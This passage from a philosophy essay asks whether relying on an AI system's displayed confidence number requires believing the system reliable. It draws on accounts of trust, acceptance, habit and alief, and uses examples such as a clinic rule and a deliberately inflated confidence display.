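Victoria McGeer disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, she thinks that trust is most substantial when the evidence doesn't support it, because the truster's hope can inspire the other person to live up to it. The daughter might welcome her parents' hope instead of resenting their doubts. This disagreement is partly about which attitude to call "trust". Either way, the parents leave their daughter in charge while seriously doubting her, so relying on a person doesn't require much confidence in them. The parents' reason, the hope of inspiring her, doesn't apply in the painting task, because a participant's reliance on the adviser doesn't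 improve its answers.

These replies show at most that trust could include a belief. To show that it does, Keren asks where the reason not to take precautions comes from. Suppose a captain orders his sergeant to act as if he trusts Private Smith. The order gives the sergeant a preemptive reason not to guard against Smith, but the sergeant may not trust Smith at all, because his reason comes from the captain rather than from his view of Smith. In trust, the reason has to come from how one sees the other person. Keren argues that optimism can't supply it, because an emotion gives no grounds for dismissing evidence. Someone afraid of a dog may forget her many harmless encounters with it, but once a friend reminds her of them, she won't cite her fear as a reason to ignore them. A belief that someone is honest and competent can supply such a reason.

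This argument works well against Jones but less well against Faulkner, who accepts preemptive reasons and thinks both sides can use them. A parent who says "I presume Sarah has it in hand" gives the same sort of reason for staying in her seat as one who says "I believe Sarah has it in hand."

### Trusting what someone says

When Susan tells David that the last train leaves at eleven and he takes her word for it, his trust results in a belief about the train. Keren thinks cases like this favour doxastic accounts of trust, and he poses two challenges to their opponents.

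The first challenge is to explain why trusting a speaker leads to believing what she says. A doxastic account explains this easily. David believes Susan is honest and knows the timetable, so he treats her statement as good evidence. If he can trust her without believing either of these things, it is unclear why he should form any belief about the train. Jones says that trust tends to produce beliefs, as emotions do. Keren objects that a tendency is not enough, because taking a speaker's word for something requires believing it, whereas a person can fear something without believing it is dangerous.

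In 2007 Faulkner suggested that a hearer who trusts a speaker need only accept what she says and need not believe it. But if David caught the early train "on the assumption" that Susan was right, and told everyone else he had no idea whether she was, Susan would hardly feel that he trusted her. Faulkner conceded that speakers expect more than acceptance. In later work he says that every account of trust has to allow that people who trust a speaker believe what she says, and he explains this by their presumption that she is trustworthy. Because David presumes that Susan is trustworthy, he takes her statement to be what it appears to be, an assurance from someone who knows and takes responsibility for his getting it right.

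Whether this works depends on how strong the presumption is. A juror can presume that a defendant is innocent while having no opinion about whether he did it. If David presumed Susan's honesty in the same way, he might still suspend judgement about the train. Faulkner can make belief follow every time only if David treats Susan's honesty as settled, so that he draws conclusions from it and would be surprised to find it false. Such a presumption does nearly everything a belief does. It is less sensitive to evidence than a belief should be, but so are many actual beliefs.

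The second challenge is to explain how David can stand by his belief once he knows where it came from. People rarely keep a belief after discovering that its cause had nothing to do with its truth. If David learned that a hypnotist had planted the idea about the train, he would check the timetable. Yet people readily keep beliefs they know they formed by trusting someone. Keren concludes that David must see Susan's word as evidence, which he can do only if he believes she is trustworthy. If he has independent evidence, such as a timetable on the wall, he can keep the belief, but it no longer rests on trust.

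Hieronymi makes a similar point against Holton, who thinks that someone can decide to trust a friend's word and come to believe it as a result. Suppose she decides to trust for the sake of the friendship. She can then see that her belief came from concern for the friendship, and that this concern has no bearing on whether her friend is telling the truth. If she is rational, she will give the belief up.

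Faulkner answers by comparing a good case with a bad one. In the good case, Susan knows when the train leaves and tells David because he needs to know. In the bad case, she is lying or has no idea. The two cases may look the same to David. But his trust leads him to the truth in the good case, and Faulkner thinks this is enough to make his belief reasonable in both, though it is justified only in the good one. He draws an analogy with sight, where someone who hallucinates a tree can reasonably believe there is a tree because such experiences lead to the truth when nothing has gone wrong.

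This account may explain why an onlooker would call David reasonable. It helps David less when he asks himself why he should believe the train leaves at eleven, because he can't tell which case he is in. If he has no view about which case it is, he also has no view about whether he is right about the train. If he thinks he is probably in the good case, he thinks Susan is probably honest and well informed, which is the belief Keren says he needs.

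The comparison with sight does help with people who never ask why they believe what they do. Most of us believe our eyes without first forming an opinion of our eyesight. A tradition that Faulkner traces to Thomas Reid extends this to testimony and holds that hearers have a right to believe what people tell them unless they have reason for doubt. Such a hearer need only have no doubts about the speaker. Keren's challenge therefore has most force for people who reflect on their beliefs, and it allows for unreflective hearers who have no belief about the speaker's reliability.

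Faulkner also uses one of Hieronymi's own cases against her. A friend whom others blame for a serious mistake tells you that she is innocent and asks you to trust her. In many Hollywood plots, the evidence points to the friend's guilt and the hero trusts her anyway. Faulkner argues that if trust required belief, the evidence should make trusting her impossible. But on Faulkner's own view, the hero also believes that she is innocent, so he already holds at least one belief against the evidence, and he can believe in her honesty against it too. Keren allows that such a belief may be unjustified. He thinks that a young man in love may have good reason to trust his sweetheart even if the evidence doesn't justify his belief in her.

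A further objection of Faulkner's is harder to answer. He asks what a hearer's belief in a speaker's trustworthiness rests on. If it rests on the assurance she has just given, it can't be a reason for taking that assurance to be genuine, since liars give assurances too. If it rests on evidence about her record, the hearer seems to be checking up on her rather than trusting her. This is a problem for those, like Hieronymi, who say that the belief must not rest on ordinary evidence. Keren avoids it by letting the belief rest on evidence and using preemptive reasons to explain what makes the attitude trust. David may know from long experience that Susan is reliable, and so doesn't check the timetable tonight.

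Keren's case is stronger for hearers who stop to think, but Reid's followers and Faulkner make it plausible that some trusting hearers have no belief about the speaker. So the critics cannot derive their premise from the meaning of "trust" alone.

### Speakers and instruments

A user may accept a display's "90% sure" much as David takes Susan's word, or she may read it as she would a thermometer. Hieronymi borrows the thermometer image from Richard Moran to describe someone who treats a friend's statement only as reliable evidence, and so relies on the friend without trusting her.

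Keren has a test for whether someone is asking you to take her word or only giving you evidence. If Sandy says "take my word for it" and you do, she can't then scold you for failing to weigh the other evidence. Evelyn, who only gives you some very good evidence, can. By this test, a medical AI company that would blame a doctor for following the AI's 90% figure without looking at the scan is offering the figure as evidence. If the company tells doctors they needn't look, it is asking them to take its word.

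People who consult a confidence number before deciding what to do mostly use it as evidence of how likely the AI is to be wrong. Like the shop owner with the camera, they are taking a precaution, in this case against the AI's mistakes. To that extent they don't trust the AI in Keren's sense, though they may trust the number. Blind trust in the Confidence Game is closer to Keren's idea of trust, but adjusting the number would have no effect there.

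The Stanford participants, who often stuck to their own first answers, also behaved more like people weighing evidence. Keren describes two doctors, Reina and Rebecca, who examine a patient separately and then compare diagnoses. Each relies on the other and on her own examination, so their agreement gives both more reason for confidence. Two other doctors, Tim and Tom, each adopt a diagnosis only because the other holds it, and once they discover this, neither has any reason left to believe it. The participants were in Reina's position because they could weigh the advice against their own view of the painting.

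Someone who uses a number as evidence seems to need a belief about its reliability, whether or not trust requires one. A number supports a conclusion only if it is more likely to appear when the conclusion is true than when it is false. If a nurse thought that a thermometer was as likely to show 39°C for a healthy patient as for a feverish one, she would have no reason to treat that reading as evidence of a fever.

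The same reasoning shows how strong the belief has to be. Suppose a user thinks that half of an AI's answers are right, so her odds on the next one are 1 to 1. The display shows 86%, and she comes to think that this answer is 86% likely to be right, which is odds of about 6 to 1. The rule for updating odds is

odds after the number = odds before × P(number | answer right) / P(number | answer wrong).

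For the odds to go from 1:1 to 6:1, the fraction must be about 6. So she is treating an 86% as about six times as likely to appear beside a right answer as beside a wrong one. She needn't have done the calculation or put the thought into words. But if learning that the number appears just as often beside wrong answers as beside right ones wouldn't change her confidence, it is hard to see how she was using it as evidence.

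Defenders of non-doxastic accounts can agree with this. Faulkner distinguishes *affective* trust, which a person can betray, from *predictive* trust, which we can also have in cars and ice. Trusting ice in the predictive sense means relying on it to hold your weight and believing that it will. He denies that affective trust includes a belief about the outcome, but he thinks predictive trust, the kind an instrument reader has, does include one. Still, people glance at a clock and act on it without considering whether it is right, much like the unreflective hearer whom Reid's followers describe. They may have a background belief that the clock works, or they may only lack doubts.

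### If only agents can be trusted

Many philosophers think nobody can trust a machine in the full sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Jones's remark that we can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Hardin wrote that he wouldn't trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one designed to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily.

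Hatherley applies this view to medical AI in two arguments. On the accounts that Hardin, Baier and Jones give, trust concerns a person's motives, and an AI has no motives, so it has no goodwill towards its users. On other accounts, trusting someone places an obligation on her, and we can blame her if she fails to meet it. If an AI misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, it makes no sense to blame the AI, so we hold its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible. Hatherley concludes that people cannot trust an AI, just as they cannot trust the sun to rise. His premise that AI systems lack agency is easy to accept for the systems he mentions, which detect eye disease in images or predict hospital readmissions. Jones's phrase "natural or artificial" allows that people could trust an artificial system that was an agent.

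This view does not damage the critics' argument, because although they often speak of trust in AI, they can make the argument without the word. If nobody can trust an AI, an adjusted number cannot produce misplaced trust in one. But the argument requires only that the user relies on the number as evidence and that doing so involves a belief about how often such answers are right. Stan the thief, for example, does not trust the homeowner, but he does believe that she will leave at nine, and anyone who gave him a false idea of her routine would have deceived him.

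The view even helps the critics, because it makes the non-doxastic alternatives harder to apply to AI. Those accounts replace belief in reliability with optimism about someone's goodwill, readiness to resent her, or the expectation that she will respond to being counted on. None of these attitudes is appropriate towards a system that has no will, so a clear-headed user who wants the right answer has mainly the system's accuracy as a reason to rely on it. But Hatherley's argument only concerns which attitudes make sense. Someone might still feel optimistic about a friendly chatbot and follow its advice without any settled view of its accuracy.

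A user might also place full trust in the people responsible for the display. Jones counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills, so a doctor can trust the company that sells the system. If she does, she takes "90% sure" as the company's word about what its system calculated. Keren's challenges then apply to her as they do to David. If she asks herself why she believes the number, she needs to think that the company is honest and knows what its system calculated. And because she trusted the company, she could feel betrayed if she learned that it had adjusted the number to change what she did, even if following the number had improved her diagnoses.

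This argument doesn't cover people who follow a number without treating it as evidence or testimony. The sergeant who obeys the order to act as if he trusts Private Smith relies on Smith, but may not believe anything good about him.

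## Relying by rule or necessity without believing the system reliable

A sergeant can leave Private Smith unguarded because the captain told him to, whatever he thinks of Smith. Designers can use cases like this to answer the critics. If people can act on an output they don't believe, a number that changes what they do may not do so by changing what they believe.

### Acceptance and belief

Philosophers usually make this point by separating acceptance from belief. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, L. Jonathan Cohen (1992) defines believing something as being disposed to feel that it is true when one considers the matter. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. He asks, for example, whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors can't help believing or what they choose to accept. A juror might feel certain that the defendant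 is guilty and still vote to acquit because the prosecution hasn't proved it. Engel notes that the standard example is a defence lawyer who argues from a story he doesn't believe.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, draws a similar distinction and ties acceptance to the context in which a person is making a decision. In one of his examples, three people are deciding whether to build a house together. Each subcontractor has quoted a price range, and the three agree to assume that every job will cost the top of its range. Suppose the highest prices total $200,000 and the middle ones $175,000. If the group has $190,000 to spend, it will drop the project, even though each member thinks the house would probably cost less than $190,000.

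Frost-Arnold (2014), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, uses the example to show four differences between acceptance and reasonable belief. The builders' assumption holds only while they plan together, and any of them who had to bet on the final cost would return to a figure nearer $175,000. They adopted the assumption to simplify their discussion, whereas a belief depends mainly on evidence. They also chose to adopt it, and people can't ordinarily choose their beliefs. Finally, they would not have been inconsistent if they had assumed the lowest prices a week earlier to find out how cheap the house could be.

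Accepting something involves acting on it, not just imagining that it is true. The builders act on their assumption. Frost-Arnold can work out that she would have to find her cat a new home if she became severely allergic to it, but she doesn't ring the animal shelter. Acceptance also differs from pretence. Someone who accepts that a friend is innocent of a crime plans a dinner party as if the accusation didn't count against inviting her, while someone who only pretends to accept it must also plan how to hide his doubts.

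Frost-Arnold argues that because acceptance leads to action, nobody can reasonably accept something against overwhelming evidence. She couldn't, for example, decide to trust a known con artist with her savings. But people can still accept something they doubt. She quotes Holton, who says that to rely on you he needn't believe that you will come through, though he does need to "lack the belief that you will fail". On this view, a user can accept an AI's answer with no idea whether it is right, but not if they are convinced that it is wrong.

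### Acceptance in accounts of trust

*On Telling and Trusting* (Faulkner, 2007) used acceptance to explain trust in what a speaker says, and Frost-Arnold extends it to trust of every kind. On her account, you trust someone to do something if you either believe or accept that they will do it, and you plan on that basis. Either way you are vulnerable, because your plans may fail if they let you down. Frost-Arnold adds that her account of this attitude also applies to reliance without trust, which makes it useful to designers.

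The parents who leave their unreliable daughter in charge of the house hope to improve her by accepting that she will look after it. Frost-Arnold describes two further reasons for accepting what one doesn't believe. In *coping trust*, a person does this to save effort or worry. Her example is a patient who faces a minor procedure with a doctor she hardly knows, in an area where the media have reported lax oversight of doctors. Investigating him would take time and make her anxious, so she decides to plan her recovery on the assumption that he is trustworthy. Many people who use an AI they can't evaluate are in a similar position.

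In *corrective trust*, a hearer who suspects she is prejudiced gives a speaker more credit than she feels inclined to give. A user who knows she dismisses advice from machines too quickly could treat an AI the same way. But her reason would be evidence of her own bias, and that evidence also supports a higher opinion of the AI. Frost-Arnold's more distinctive reason for corrective trust is the wish not to wrong the speaker, and an image classifier can't be wronged in that way.

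Keren objects that acceptance of this kind isn't trust in a speaker. Frost-Arnold had replied to a similar worry that accepting a claim means reasoning from it, which is more than acting as if it were true. Keren thinks this reply misses the difficulty, which is that acceptance varies with context. David could reason from what Susan told him about the train and still disown it to everyone else, so he wouldn't be trusting her in the way she expected.

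The objection shows that acceptance doesn't explain what it is to trust what someone says, but designers can grant this because they want reliance. In the painting task, the researchers scored final answers, so a participant who switches to "Baroque" for the purposes of the task has relied on the advice as much as the designer hoped, even if she later tells a friend that she has no idea whether the painting is Baroque. She hasn't let the adviser down either, since there is no expectation on its part that anyone will believe it.

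Some definitions of reliance would rule out relying on a system without believing it reliable. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) quotes Freiman's description of mere reliance as "acting in light of the probability that technology will perform successfully". If the user has to consider that probability herself, reliance includes an estimate of reliability by definition. But someone else may have considered it on her behalf, and a definition can't establish what people think when they follow a machine.

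A harder problem for designers is that acceptance doesn't explain why the displayed number matters. Suppose a user accepts an answer displayed at 83% but wouldn't have accepted it at 72%. If she accepted answers only to save effort or avoid worry, she would have had the same reason at either number. The higher number seems to matter to her because it suggests a smaller risk of error. If so, she is using it as evidence, which requires a belief about how reliable the number is. Frost-Arnold herself notes that people accept things more readily when a mistake would do little harm, and it is hard to weigh a possible mistake without some idea of how likely it is.

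A rule can create the case designers need, in which the number changes what a person does even though that person doesn't treat it as evidence.

### A clinic's rule

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to judge from photographs whether a wound is infected. The clinic tells its nurses to follow the system whenever it displays a confidence of 80% or more, and otherwise to examine the wound themselves. The system classifies one wound as infected with a calibrated confidence of 72%, but the screen shows 83% because the designer has adjusted the display. The nurse therefore starts treatment for infection instead of examining the wound.

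Her opinion of the system may not have changed since that morning. Three nurses might work on the ward, one who admires the system, one who thinks it is poor, and one who has never considered how good it is. At 72% all three examine the wound, and at 83% all three start the treatment. Changing their opinions would not change what they do. Like the sergeant, each has an instruction that gives her a reason not to act on her own view.

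The sceptical nurse needs only the premise that the clinic requires treatment at 80% or more. She doesn't even have to accept that the wound is infected. She may take a swab in case the system is wrong, which Frost-Arnold would count as a sign of distrust because she is trying to reduce her vulnerability to its mistakes. A rule can therefore produce reliance with less commitment than acceptance involves.

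Real nurses would sometimes override the rule, and the sceptic would probably do so more often than her colleagues, so nurses' opinions of the system would still have some influence. But obedience to an institution often matters more. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that, in legal and organisational settings, reliance varied more with the pressure to answer for one's decisions than with measured trust.

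To apply the rule, the nurse has to believe that the screen shows 83%, that 83 is more than 80, and that the rule is in force. These beliefs are all true, and none of them concerns how often the system is right. If the adjustment produces reliance through a false belief about reliability, that belief is not one of these three.

### Where a belief may remain

The manager who wrote the rule may have based it on a belief about the system's reliability. Suppose she chose 80% because nurses working alone are right 85% of the time, and the time they save by following the system is worth as much to the clinic as five points of accuracy. This is the reliance threshold again, except that the clinic calculates it for its staff. Her choice makes sense only if she believes that answers displayed at 80% are right about 80% of the time.

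The adjustment makes that belief false. In the Stanford formula, keeping α at 1 and setting β to about 0.64 turns 72% into 83% and 68% into 80%. The nurses still follow the manager's rule exactly, but they now follow the system whenever the calibrated confidence is at least 68%. For the wound at 72%, the system's chance of being right is eight points below the lowest the clinic was willing to accept.

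The manager, however, still believes that 80% on the screen means 80%. The critics said that an adjusted number works by changing a belief about reliability. For the clinic, they would have to say that it works because someone already holds such a belief and doesn't know that the adjustment has made it false. That is a small revision to their claim. The adjustment affects what happens on the ward only while the manager doesn't know about it. If the designer told her, she could raise the cut-off to 88%, and the nurses would go back to treating the same patients as before.

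The nurse probably also assumes, falsely, that "83%" means an 83% chance of infection, and she may tell the patient so. But this belief may not be why she relies on the system. One way to tell is to ask what she would do if she learned about the adjustment. If she would carry on until the clinic changed its rule, the belief made no difference to what she did. If she would start examining wounds marked in the low 80s, her obedience depended on the assumption that the number had not been altered. A conscientious nurse might well start examining them, since she presumably follows the rule because she thinks it serves her patients.

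If the manager chose her cut-off by trial, the adjustment would require no false belief, but it would also achieve nothing. Suppose she tried several cut-offs with the adjusted display already in place, compared how patients fared, and found that 80% worked best. She would correctly believe that the rule works, without taking the figure "80%" literally. But with a calibrated display, the same trials would have led her to a cut-off of 68%, and the nurses would have treated the same patients.

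The designer has a stronger case if the rule was adopted carelessly. The manager may have copied the 80% figure from another hospital's handbook without forming any view of the system, and the handbook's author may have picked it because it was a round number. The adjusted display now changes which patients receive treatment, and nobody's belief about the system's accuracy explains why. This is a counterexample to the critics' premise that users rely on a system because they believe it reliable enough. But it does little to recommend adjusted confidence, because it depends on a clinic that never asked whether its rule was any good.

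Designers and critics can both confuse the belief that justifies adopting a policy with the beliefs a person needs to apply it. Even if the nurse can apply the rule without any view of the system's accuracy, the clinic may have needed one to adopt the rule sensibly. So a critic who shows that a sensible manager needs such a view would still have to show that the nurse holds it.

A person can make the same separation within her own life. Suppose a radiographer reads a careful evaluation of an AI system in January and decides to follow the system whenever it displays 80% or more. By June she applies her policy without thinking about the system's accuracy. This is not foolish, since people have limited resources and need to coordinate with one another and with themselves, so they settle some questions in advance (Bratman, 1999). If the designer adjusts the display in March, the radiographer's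 January belief is out of date, but she goes on acting on the conclusion she drew from it. Unlike the nurse, she can drop her policy whenever she likes, so keeping it suggests that she still assumes the display means what it did in January, even if she never puts the assumption into words.

### Low trust and high reliance among students

Besides rules, a lack of good alternatives sometimes leads people to follow systems they think little of. Pal and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students about how they used AI and human help, and concluded that the students used AI heavily even though they distrusted it, while avoiding the human experts they trusted.

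As part of interviews lasting 60 to 75 minutes, participants read pairs of short explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human source and one from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the explanations wrong, such as one that described a loop current as flowing through a single component. Participants judged the pairs first without labels, then with either accurate or swapped labels, and finally with the other kind. Each time, they chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence from 0 to 10 and reasoned aloud. The subject suited the task because the students knew enough to follow the explanations but not always enough to spot the errors.

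Pal and colleagues report no figures from the comparisons. Their main finding comes from the students' accounts of how they look for help. One student trusted teaching assistants because they knew the subject, but didn't want to bother them. Others feared looking incompetent. The students said that AI invents things and reasons poorly, yet they valued it because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One called it "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another knew that AI makes mistakes but could check its answers in private, and so used it more than they probably should. Pal and colleagues infer that judgements of competence drive trust while social factors drive reliance, and that the two may operate independently.

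Eight interviews can show that low trust and high reliance occur together, but not how common the combination is. The students all studied computer science, and the researchers recruited them through class forums and referrals. The students also reported their own reliance, and without a log of how often they asked an AI or a teaching assistant for help, nobody can check whether they behaved as they described. They may also have said they distrusted AI because they expected the researchers to approve.

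The students may have distrusted the AI for some uses and relied on it for others. Paaßen and colleagues note that people can trust and distrust the same system, for instance when they trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them. A student may distrust an AI's calculations and use it mostly for explanations. The student who checks the AI's answers in private relies on it for a first attempt, which requires much less confidence than handing in its answer unread.

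The students said plainly that they thought the AI's reliability was low, so even taken at face value, the interviews don't show people relying on AI without any belief about its reliability. The reliance threshold explains why they could act on a low estimate, since getting help from a person is more of a burden to them. Suppose that solving a problem is worth 20 to a student. A teaching assistant will solve it with a probability of 0.95, but the student counts the wait and the embarrassment as a loss of 9, so she expects 19 − 9 = 10. The AI will solve it with a probability of only 0.6, but she counts the effort of asking as a loss of 1, so she expects 12 − 1 = 11. She uses the AI even though she considers it much less reliable than the teaching assistant. If her estimate of the AI fell to 0.5, she would expect 9 and ask the teaching assistant instead. Her belief still affects what she does,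 although an observer who compared only her trust in each source with how often she used it would see her using the source she trusted less more often.

The interviews do not show whether the students' beliefs about the AI's reliability affected how often they used it. To test this, the researchers could have given some of the students accurate but discouraging evidence about the AI's record on circuit problems, then counted how often each group used it. If use was the same in both groups among students who had other help available, that would be evidence that people can rely on an AI regardless of how reliable they think it is.

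The study is also less useful to designers than its headline finding suggests. Pal and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that when students use AI for its convenience and privacy, expressions of uncertainty will change how much they trust it but not how much they use it. If they are right, a higher confidence number would improve such a student's opinion of the AI without changing her behaviour, which is the opposite of what a designer who targets reliance wants. The number could still sway a student who is undecided between the AI and the teaching assistant, but only by raising her estimate, as the critics say. A student with nobody else to ask at 2 AM gains from asking the AI as long as its chance of success is above 5%, so it makes no difference to her whether the screen shows 72% or 83%.

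## Relying by habit and without questioning

Most people who follow an AI are not required to by a rule like the clinic's, and they could do the work themselves or ask someone else. Many have used the system for so long that they no longer wonder whether it is right. If people can follow an AI without thinking about its reliability, designers have another way to argue that raising reliance changes people's behavior without changing their beliefs.

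### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that seems to fit such users. To trust something to do its job, in his sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will work with a disposition to turn aside questions about whether to accept this. Both come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome them. Nguyen models the pair on Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person who resolves to do something also intends not to reconsider it. People need to leave some things unquestioned because they can't check everything they depend on.

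This kind of trust doesn't require the other party to have motives, so people can place it in objects, as climbers do in their ropes. Nguyen follows his online calendar and lets Google's ordering of search results direct his attention. He accepts that another kind of trust can only be placed in agents, which is the kind Hatherley says nobody can have in an AI. He thinks people can feel betrayed by a phone or a rope, much as they can by a failing memory, because they had made it part of how they think and act.

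Trust in this sense differs from hesitant reliance. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes examines the ground before each step. She relies on it whenever she puts her weight down, but she doesn't trust it. Halfway up a climbing wall, a beginner and an experienced climber both depend on the rope for their lives, but the beginner keeps worrying about it, while the experienced climber trusts it and thinks only about the climb.

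Nguyen describes trusting as having settled one's mind, which sounds much like believing, but one of his cases seems to separate the two. After another driver hit him head-on, he lost his trust in other drivers, although he would have given the same assessment of the average driver before and after the crash. He still relied on them as much as before. His opinion of other drivers was therefore not enough for trust. But the case doesn't show that he could have trusted them without that opinion, and designers need an example of that.

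Nguyen's toddler, who eats whatever his father hands him, comes closer to trusting without belief. The boy has no reasons for his trust, and Nguyen thinks it is more primitive than attributing goodwill to his father. Still, people believe many things without having reasons, and the boy would presumably be astonished if the food hurt him. In another example, a memory researcher called Esi doubts the reliability of human memory in general, including her own, but never questions her memory of what she had for breakfast. Her general doubts don't stop her from believing that she ate what she remembers eating.

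Settling a question might instead mean closing it without reaching an answer. A man on a plane can stop wondering whether he left the oven on because he can do nothing about it until he lands. But the climber hasn't closed the question of the rope this way, because she would then still have reason to be afraid. Nguyen recounts how climbers learn to trust their gear by jumping off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them. Their evidence that the rope will hold turns into "a confidence so complete that it recedes into the background", which is a good description of a belief that someone no longer notices.

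A user who checks the confidence number before taking an answer may still trust the number itself in this sense. Nguyen warns that people who build complex technology into their thinking are open to "subterranean tinkering", since a company can change how its search engine works without their knowing. A software update that inflated the confidence numbers would be an example. If the user never asks whether 83% still means what it did, she is probably taking for granted that it does.

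### Habit and the devaluation test

Psychologists' definition of habit leaves less room for an unnoticed belief. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López et al., 2026) contrasts habits with goal-directed actions, which people perform to get an outcome they want. A cue triggers a habit directly, so the habit can persist even when the person no longer wants its outcome.

A habit and an action done for its outcome can look the same from outside. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might want the food, or the sight of the lever might trigger the press. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that Adams and Dickinson developed to tell these apart. Researchers first train rats to press the lever. They then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing it with a drug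 that causes nausea. They put the rats back with the lever but deliver no food, so that the rats can't learn anything new from the results of pressing. After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want. After extensive training they keep pressing, which researchers call a habit.

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show the same change in people. Tricomi and colleagues succeeded in 2009 with volunteers who pressed keys for snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, people with one day of training pressed less for it, while those with three days of training kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues later tried to produce habits through longer training in five experiments, using several tasks, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one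 wrist and checked whether the students still pressed the pedal for that side. Students with 33 practice trials per signal were no more likely to press it than students with two.

Other groups repeated the snack experiment, found that many people kept pressing after only one day of training, and concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, so they used money instead and made a response that had earned money lose it. Most of the 107 students in their main analysis stopped making the losing response, and it made no difference whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who carried on had often misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports on another test, in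 which the response that used to earn the reward now prevents it. That test didn't reveal trained habits in people either.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think people can usually suppress a habit when they have time to think. They cite experiments in which habitual responses appeared only when participants had to respond quickly. So habit more plausibly explains reliance on an AI by a radiographer with forty scans left to read than by someone considering a painting at leisure.

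### A devaluation test for AI advice

A similar experiment could test whether people follow AI advice out of habit. Participants would classify images for several days with the help of an AI and its confidence numbers, and earn money for correct answers. The researchers would then stop giving feedback and remove the reason to follow the advice, either by telling participants that the AI's answers and numbers were now random or by paying for wrong answers instead. In the second case, a participant who still used the numbers as evidence would choose against the AI when its confidence was high.

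The second version bears more directly on beliefs about reliability. If a participant understands that the answers are random and still accepts whatever appears beside a 90%, her reason can't be that she thinks the AI is probably right. The researchers would have to check that each participant had understood this, because someone who suspected a trick and still thought the AI was good would seem to be acting from habit. They would also need a group with little training for comparison, since a habit should grow stronger with practice.

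One set of experiments raised the value of a correct answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, deliberately choosing questions the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. With nothing at stake, those who could ask the AI for advice did so on an average of 5.44 questions. When they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, the average was 4.93. In a repeat with a reminder of the stakes before every question, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53.

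A purely automatic response wouldn't depend on the stakes, so some of the asking was deliberate. The small drop is only weak evidence of habit, because nobody had told the participants that the advice was bad, and they had good reason to keep asking if they thought the AI knew about films. They also answered only six questions, so any habit must have come from their use of AI elsewhere.

### Tacit belief and alief

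Critics can accept that a user never thinks about an AI's reliability and still say that she believes it is reliable. Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) argued in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe something is to have, for the most part, a certain set of dispositions. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked, will go to the fridge when she wants one, and will be surprised to find none. She needn't be thinking about beer at the time. In the same way, a user who follows an AI's answers, builds further conclusions on them and is surprised when one turns out wrong has most of the dispositions of someone who thinks the AI is reliable. On this account, she tacitly believes that it is.

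But following the system's answers is only one of these dispositions. A user might accept every answer, yet call the system mediocre and shrug when it fails. Schwitzgebel thinks that in some mixed cases it is wrong to say simply that the person believes or that she doesn't.

A user who relies on an AI without questioning it has what Tamar Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, calls an *alief*, an automatic, associative response that links an impression, a feeling and an urge to act. Gendler's example is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe that it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble and want to get off. Their alief conflicts with their belief. Similarly, a user might believe that an AI is mediocre but feel that the matter is settled when she sees a big green 90%.

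A woman who sets her own watch five minutes fast is a closer example to adjusted confidence. She knows the watch is fast but still hurries when it shows 8:55. If she hurries while remembering the adjustment, the wrong number has changed her behaviour and left her beliefs about the time correct. An adjusted confidence number might work the same way. A designer could test this by telling users exactly how much the display inflates the figures. If they followed the advice as often as before, a false belief would be a poor explanation for their reliance. But the watch may work mainly because she forgets the five minutes or doesn't bother to subtract them, in which case she briefly has the wrong time in mind.

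Gendler's distinction suggests the same experiment as the devaluation test. Beliefs ought to change when the evidence does, while aliefs can persist. A user with a tacit belief in the AI should stop following it once she learns that its answers are random, but a user with only an alief might still feel inclined to follow it because of the 90%. Good evidence of an alief would be a user who sincerely says that the number is worthless and accepts the answer anyway. Slow change alone wouldn't be enough, since participants in Biswas and colleagues' delegation experiment revised ordinary beliefs about an AI only about half as far as they should have.

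### Habits that respond to a number

Designers who appeal to habit face a difficulty. If a user accepts every answer automatically, she will accept this one whether the number is 72% or 83%, so adjusting the number achieves nothing. If she would have checked the answer at 72%, critics can reply, as they do to the appeal to acceptance, that she is using the number as evidence.

Designers can reply that people respond to many signals without treating them as evidence. An experienced driver brakes at a red light before she has thought about what it means. Suppose a user has spent a year with a calibrated display and has learned to accept answers marked in the 80s, which have nearly always worked out, and to check those marked in the low 70s, which have often caused her trouble. By now she clicks to accept an answer marked "83%" as automatically as the driver brakes. She doesn't read the number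 as odds of about five to one, and a blue triangle in its place could have had the same effect.

This is a coherent account of how a number could change reliance without changing a belief, but it depends on how the user learned the response. Rewards strengthen habits, so how strongly a user responds to "83%" depends on how often following it has led to good results. As with the manager who chose her cut-off by trial, adjusting the numbers from the first day would not increase reliance, because the user would learn to treat an 83 as cautiously as a calibrated 72. The designer can increase reliance this way only by changing the numbers after the user has formed the habit on accurate ones, and the increase lasts only until experience weakens the habit.

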